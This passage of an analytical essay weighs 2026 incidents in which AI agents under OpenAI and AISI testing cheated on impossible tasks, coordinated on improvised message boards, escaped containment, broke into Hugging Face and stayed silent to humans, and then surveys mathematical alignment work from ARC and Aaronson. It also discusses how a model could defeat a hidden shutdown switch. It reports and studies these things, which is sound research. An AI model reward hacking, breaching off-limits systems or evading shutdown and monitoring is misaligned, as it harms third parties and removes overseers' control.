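The comparison is strong evidence that hopeless tasks led agents to cheat, though it is not a controlled experiment, since the unsolved tasks may differ from the rest in other ways. At AISI, a mistake in the instructions led agents in some runs to conclude that no permitted solution existed. However, some agents there misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

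The faulty test helps explain what set off the behaviour, but it is a weak excuse. People in ordinary jobs will also give agents impossible tasks, often without knowing it, and will want the agents to report the problem. OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its own history of events makes the combination look less rare, because agents had been using improvised message boards since May in training runs unrelated to hacking.

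### Security failures and ordinary safeguards

Another reading is that OpenAI simply had poor security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents in the same kind of test, but those on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. It repaired the faults it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

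The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a general version of this view before the incidents, in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and think people can control it largely by familiar means, such as restricting what a system can access and monitoring what it does. Much of what happened is consistent with this. At AISI, a cautious maintainer stopped the worst attempt, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. OpenAI and AISI propose mostly standard remedies, including tighter network controls, better monitoring and several independent layers of defence.

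An incident can show both poor security and a problem with the agent's alignment. A bank that leaves its vault open has poor security, but it still matters whether its employees take the money. Even good security is harder to rely on when hundreds of agents are searching for flaws at once. AISI notes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agent from succeeding, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable one.

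The events also bear on LeCun's claim, in his debate with Russell, that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would build a powerful machine without safeguards. OpenAI's engineers were not stupid, and they removed some of the safeguards for a sensible reason, which was to find out what the model could do. LeCun and several of Gates's interviewees had also hoped that other AI systems would keep watch. METR found at most six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none did so. But nobody had assigned those agents to watch the others. OpenAI later ran its automated reviewer on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

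The summer's incidents also lend some support to Barnett and his co-authors, who had predicted a long period in which AI systems misbehave visibly and people correct them. The misbehaviour was visible, caused limited damage and led to repairs. But it also revealed a weakness in their account. People have to recognise a warning before they can correct anything, and OpenAI's staff saw the message board in June but did not grasp its importance.

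### Reward hacking

OpenAI classifies the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, which it stresses is an old problem, and describes how training may have encouraged it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded for doing so. OpenAI's review found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems both became more common over the training runs behind the main model.

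This explanation is more useful than talk of a rogue machine because it identifies something developers can change. However, it was reconstructed in hindsight. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to train a second model the same way, but on tasks without the loopholes, and see whether it cheats less.

The theorists had long worried about machines that faithfully pursue a badly specified objective, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had listed reward hacking as a safety problem ten years earlier. Explaining the misconduct as reward hacking therefore does not show that the theorists were wrong, though some people treat it as if it did. The explanation does count against a more ambitious theory, in which the misconduct comes from alien drives that have little to do with what the developers rewarded, because on OpenAI's account the agents did what training had taught them to do.

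Some commentators asked whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise how powerful the new models were, according to Out-Law. AI companies do benefit when people believe their products are powerful, but a stunt would have needed the victims' cooperation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

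### Motives

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the motives behind incidents like these and how training produced them. METR's own inquiry covered only seven questions it had agreed on with OpenAI, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, although METR says the report marks any place where something important to its conclusions is missing.

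The main evidence about the agents' motives is the text they wrote as they worked. When METR says that agents "wanted" or "believed" something, it is summarising that text, which may not reveal everything that produced the behaviour. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That was far too much for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that its AI assistants made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that the assistants had misled it.

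METR also could not test its explanations on the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. In the shutdown experiments, by contrast, a rival team could change one sentence in the instructions and see whether the behaviour disappeared. Investigators who cannot rerun an incident have to choose between explanations that may fit the records equally well.

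### Rates

The incidents show that the behaviour is possible, but its frequency is much harder to estimate. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12, and Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500. They counted different things under different conditions, and neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

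A clean result would also have been hard to interpret. Suppose that none of AISI's 122 runs had contained an unsanctioned action. If the true rate were 2.5%, and the runs were independent, the chance of this would be

$$(1-0.025)^{122} \approx 0.046$$

or nearly 5%, so by the usual statistical standard a true rate of about 2.5% would still have been compatible with the result. With a true rate of 1%, a clean record would have been quite likely, at about 29%. A company that runs an agent a million times needs to know about rates far below either of these, and a hundred or so tests cannot tell it. AISI's runs were not fully independent either, since some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

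METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR studied only those that visited the board, so the figure describes how agents behaved after joining a group that was already cheating, rather than how a randomly chosen agent would behave.

In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI repeated the hacking test under more normal conditions, using the instructions and software from its products, and found that the agents' tendency to compromise off-limits systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This agrees with the shutdown experiments, where clearer instructions made a large difference. Outsiders have not confirmed OpenAI's result, and the remaining risk depends on how often people use the agents. If 5% of runs went wrong in testing,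 a hundredfold reduction would still leave 500 failures in every million comparable tasks.

### Stronger systems

Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that the newest of its three models, unlike the other two, stopped when it identified its target as real, but warned that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. AISI's results do not establish whether newer models behave better, because Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, while five other models had none. Some models clearly behave better than others in these situations, but there are too few cases to establish a trend for much more capable systems.

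The incidents should therefore change people's minds by different amounts on different questions. Anyone who doubted that a current model would deceive a stranger or break into a company to complete a task now has good reason to believe it. The theory that AI built by current methods will turn on us once it is strong enough gets much less support, because people who reject that theory could also have expected reward hacking in badly designed tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theory gave a 60% chance of incidents like these by 2026 and its denial gave 50%. Somebody who began at even odds should then raise their confidence in the theory only to

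$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.5} \approx 55\%$$

A theorist who thinks the incidents deserve more weight would have to argue that, if the denial is true, they were much less likely than this estimate. Some skeptics did expect designers to prevent such behaviour, so they should use a lower probability for the incidents if the denial is true, and change their minds more.

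## Mathematical theory as another way to check claims

Experiments and incidents show what existing systems do, so any claim about stronger ones is an extrapolation. Aaronson once complained that alignment research had neither data nor a mathematical theory. By October 2025, when he spoke to an AISI workshop, he thought it had plenty of data but still very little theory. In the written version of the talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, he called recent progress amazing but "almost entirely empirical".

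Aaronson worries that methods found by trial and error will stop working on a superintelligent machine, when they matter most. Any model that a reputable company releases will have behaved well in testing. Without theorems about what a model does on prompts unlike those in its training, he asks, how could anyone begin to tell whether it will continue to behave well? Soares wanted a theory for much the same reason.

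Like an experiment, a proof is an external check on a claim, but it covers every case that meets its assumptions rather than only the cases somebody tried. Anyone who can follow the steps can look for a mistake. But Aaronson admitted that after several years he had no systematic answer to what theorists could do for alignment, only a collection of problems on which their methods might help.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

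His favourite comes from Paul Christiano, who had reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 and later worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It builds on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, which ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes. Mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in π, though nobody has proved it. Gowers's explanation is that there is no sign of any reason for the digits to be uneven, and unevenness without a reason would be an outrageous coincidence.

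Christiano asked whether the same is true of neural networks. Suppose that a network takes $2n$ bits as its input and returns $n$ numbers, and that an output is dangerous only if all $n$ numbers are negative. If the signs behave like coin flips, each input has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving a dangerous output, so the expected number of dangerous inputs is

$$2^{2n} \times 2^{-n} = 2^n$$

When $n$ is 10, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and we should expect about 1,024 of them to be dangerous. If the outputs were fully independent, the chance of finding no dangerous inputs would be about 1 in $10^{445}$. Christiano conjectures that whenever a network with random weights has no dangerous inputs, there is a reason that someone could write down briefly enough for a computer to check.

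Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) state this precisely in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. Under the conjecture, there is a fast program that checks a proposed explanation of a network. The program must accept some reasonably short explanation for every network without dangerous inputs, but no explanation for 99% of random networks. An explanation can fall short of a full proof because the program may accept explanations for the other 1%, and networks without dangerous inputs are far rarer than that.

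One bad input is enough to show that a network is dangerous, but showing that it is safe without an explanation might require trying every input, and there are about $10^{60}$ of them when $n$ is 100. If the conjecture is true, very rare behaviour leaves a trace in the weights that somebody could in principle find, which would be good news for interpretability (the study of what happens inside networks). But the conjecture guarantees only that an explanation exists, and finding one could still be impractically slow. If the conjecture is false, Dunbar and Aaronson think we should expect inscrutable circuits inside real AI models too.

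In his talk, Aaronson was skeptical. He suspects that if a network had no dangerous inputs, the reason would usually be totally inscrutable. He likes the question anyway, because it has an answer.

A critic can't refute the conjecture by producing a network and a short proof that it has no dangerous inputs, because that proof would itself be an explanation. Eric Neyman, who works at ARC, points out that a critic could instead prove that every possible checking program misses some network, without identifying which one.

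ARC has also limited what it counts as a coincidence. Jacob Hilton, another ARC researcher, notes that 10 bits are enough to specify about a thousand patterns. If each pattern has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur for no reason, and the conjecture does not apply to those. ARC first stated the conjecture for random circuits of simple logic gates. Hilton has said ARC would give it up if the property in question turned out not to be rare in such circuits, because its occurrence would then no longer be an outrageous coincidence. Barnett and his co-authors could not find this kind of advance commitment in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

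### Which networks behave randomly

The calculation above assumed that a random network gives unrelated outputs for different inputs, but many random networks do not. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies an activation function $\sigma$ to the total. The most familiar one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. In a deep random network with ReLU, all inputs give nearly the same output. Either almost every input is then dangerous or almost none is, so Christiano's question is no longer worth asking.

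John Dunbar, an undergraduate at the University of Texas, worked out with Aaronson when this happens. They follow the correlation between a network's responses to two inputs from one layer to the next. If the correlation is zero at one layer, then at the next layer it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]}$$

where $z$ is a random number from the standard bell curve and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The correlation stays at zero only if the average of $\sigma(z)$ is zero. For ReLU the average is

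$$\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40$$

and the average square is 1/2, so two unrelated inputs already have a correlation of about 0.32 one layer later. Dunbar and Aaronson conclude that outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from ReLU is enough to achieve this. In a very wide network with plain ReLU, two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.50 reach 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three layers. With the shifted version, the correlation falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29.

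Aaronson's blog gives the shift as $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, but the integral shows that this is wrong. It also gives the average of the usual sigmoid function as zero, when the standard sigmoid averages 1/2 and the paper uses a different S-shaped curve, tanh. The paper mistakenly states the conjecture for inputs of $n$ bits. The expected number of dangerous inputs would then be one, so about 37% of random networks would have none. No program could accept all of those and still reject 99% of random networks, so the intended length must be the $2n$ bits in Aaronson's talk. None of these slips affects the main result, and anyone who knows some calculus can find them without having an opinion about AI risk.

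Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge that their result relies on an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width, and that the network may have to be exponentially wider than it is deep. The result also leaves Christiano's question open, since it establishes only which random networks it makes sense to ask about.

### Estimating an average without sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its research around a goal that is easier to measure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding networks' outputs. The usual way to find a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. ARC wants to calculate the average from the weights, without running the network.

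If the input to a single ReLU neuron follows a standard normal distribution, the integral above gives its exact average output, which is 0.3989 to four decimal places. Estimating that average by running the neuron on 100 random inputs typically gives an error of about 0.06, and even with 10,000 inputs the error is typically about 0.006.

A whole network has no such simple formula, so Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use an approximation in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (An MLP is a plain network in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer.) They start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. They track the averages and how pairs of neurons vary together. In the more detailed versions, they also track how the distribution departs from a bell curve.

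For a fixed number of layers, they prove that the best version can be $n$ times faster than sampling at reaching a given small error, where $n$ is now the number of neurons in a layer. The proof covers a simplified class of activation functions that leaves out ReLU, so they tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

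Wu and colleagues could check for errors by comparing every estimate with the average of about 17 billion samples. They also correctly predicted how quickly the error would shrink as networks got wider, and that it would stop shrinking if they left out two particular corrections. This is the kind of evidence a machine-learning reviewer expects from an ablation, and it goes well beyond the evidence for logical induction, whose only known algorithm is far too slow to use.

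The method does best on rare events, which matter most for safety. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 569,500 and somebody runs the network 5,695 times. They will have a 99% chance of never seeing it and concluding that its probability is zero. If they see it once, their estimate will be 100 times too high. With a similar amount of arithmetic, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities this small in random networks with four hidden layers, with a typical error of under 30%. A method like this would be very valuable if it worked on real models.

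The methods do not yet work on real systems. The networks in these experiments were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs were random numbers. Such a network does nothing useful and has no goals to conceal. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one tiny network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves a claim for the simplest case and then shows how to get from each case to the next. The next step here would be to update the estimate each time training adjusts the weights, which ARC expects to be much more difficult. ARC acknowledges in the same post that the methods often take longer than sampling on an actual computer, because nobody has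 optimised the code.

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to estimate the outputs of random networks with eight hidden layers, a depth at which its own methods had begun to fail. ARC strongly expects the best possible method to avoid sampling entirely, but contestants could use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, offered $100,000 in prizes and scheduled the results for 1 October 2026.

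In August, one entrant reported in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) that, on that round's 16-layer networks, a blend of three parts calculation from the weights and one part sampling did better than either alone. The figures are self-reported, and a better method might need no sampling. Still, ARC made a prediction that its opponents could try to beat, and the score did not depend on anybody's judgment.

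### What a proof leaves out

Aaronson's own watermark shows how narrow a mathematical guarantee can be. It leaves the model's probabilities for each word unchanged, so it doesn't make the writing worse, but a student can still remove the watermark by asking for an essay in French and running the result through Google Translate.

Another of Aaronson's examples is a hidden off switch. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued that, for certain kinds of model, somebody could plant a secret command in the weights that nobody else could find in a reasonable time. The argument assumes that some standard problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe, and other researchers have since pointed out technical difficulties with it. Developers might use such a command to shut down a model that had started to kill people. Even a proof that the model could not find the command would not make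 the plan safe, because the model could surround itself with code that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a successor that lacks the switch. Aaronson would like a definition of a switch that a model can't remove without damaging its own abilities, but nobody has come up with one yet.

Safety itself is the hardest thing to define. When OpenAI recruited Aaronson in 2022, its alignment team was excited about theorems showing that a weak but honest checker can force a powerful, dishonest machine to tell the truth. Those theorems apply only to claims stated mathematically. Aaronson asked how anyone would state mathematically that an AI will be nice and do what he wants, and suggested that this might be 90% of the problem.

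ARC's approach avoids part of this difficulty, because a network's average output is well defined even if nobody can define niceness. But anyone using the approach to prevent a catastrophe would still need a formula for detecting one from the output.

### Whether the assumptions can be realistic

The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of safe learning, and Rohin Shah discussed this at length online some years before Aaronson's talk. Shah objected to theoretical guarantees of safety, though not to theory in general. His reason was that a proof about a complicated environment needs assumptions, and he thought it very hard to find true ones.

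He gave the example of a bridge whose designer assumes that no force on it will exceed some limit and proves that it will stand. The bridge then collapses because of resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm build up into a large swing. Kosoy replied that the example supports theory. Resonance follows from the ordinary equations of motion, so a designer who uses those equations to prove the bridge stable has covered resonance even without thinking of it. She argued that a theorist needs a reasonable set of assumptions rather than a list of everything that could go wrong.

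The physics supports both of them. In a simple model of a swaying bridge, a steady force $F$ bends the structure by $F/k$, where $k$ is its stiffness. The same force applied in rhythm with the bridge's natural sway bends it by

$$\frac{F}{k} \times \frac{1}{2\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ measures how quickly the swaying dies down. If $\zeta$ is 0.01, the bridge bends 50 times as far. A designer who used the equations of motion would be unable to prove the bridge safe and would find out why. A designer who considered only steady forces would have a valid proof and a bridge that falls down, which is what Shah feared. For bridges, we know which equations to use. Nobody has comparable equations for how a trained network will behave in the world.

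Kosoy suggested how a theorem about networks might connect to safety. Suppose somebody proved that a certain kind of network can learn any function in some large class to a given accuracy. If what a person would decide after thinking for a day is a function in that class, and those decisions are safe, then a network trained to imitate the person is safe too. Shah expected to find at least one of the connecting assumptions implausible. He also predicted that any such theorem would either require an impossible number of examples or exclude most of the tasks people use networks for. If a learner needs an example for every combination of ten values per input, a function with only 20 inputs requires $10^{20}$ examples. Kosoy welcomed the prediction because a theorem could prove it wrong.

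They also disagreed about how people extrapolate without mathematics. Shah pointed out that programmers rarely prove anything about their code but cope well with new problems. Kosoy answered that trial and error is fine for cheap or familiar tasks, but that nobody would send a spaceship to Mars that way. Engineers test the parts on Earth, but they need a theory to predict from those tests how the parts will work on the way to Mars. Kosoy's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks experiments on today's models are enough, but it doesn't show that researchers will find a suitable theory in time.

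Shah had the better argument on timing. He imagined having to say whether 21 unseen coin flips came up mostly heads. You could easily build a machine that misreports each flip 1% of the time, or you could try to build one that never errs, with only a 50% chance of finishing it before you need it. The flawed machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time. Relying on the perfect one gives the right answer 75% of the time, since you have to guess if it isn't ready. Kosoy accepted that compromises might be necessary under time pressure, but she saw no reason to give up on realistic models so early when people could work on both.

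Shah said two things would change his mind. One was a mathematical definition of safety that he thought captured the idea without moving the difficulty somewhere else. The other was a program that could determine whether any given AI system was safe, even if it needed unlimited computing power. The work of ARC and of Dunbar and Aaronson meets neither condition.

### Funding and odds

Few people do this research. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, one to ten people work full time on ARC's approach. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has given Aaronson a three-year grant to build a group at the University of Texas that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. He wants it to be a kind of consulting shop where other safety researchers can bring problems. AISI also funded some of ARC's work through its Alignment Project.

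Christiano went back to ARC in the summer of 2026 to run it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he wants another approach ready in case they do. He doesn't expect more incidents to lead researchers to the missing idea. In his view, a model that tries to hack Hugging Face for a reward and one that tries to overthrow the US government would differ mainly in capability.

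His plan depends on two beliefs. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. Physicists and mathematicians have nearly always explained surprising results eventually, but nobody can predict from the weights of GPT-5.6 how often it will solve a simple kind of maths problem. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was. The conjecture behind ARC's work is bold. Wu and colleagues point out that it would imply that somebody who knew how two chess programs were trained could estimate how often one would beat the other without making them play.

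Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, which he considers exceptional for a small group. These are personal judgments, and he has an interest in recruiting people to the project. But he calls the plan a "specific and falsifiable technical bet", and says that if it fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.
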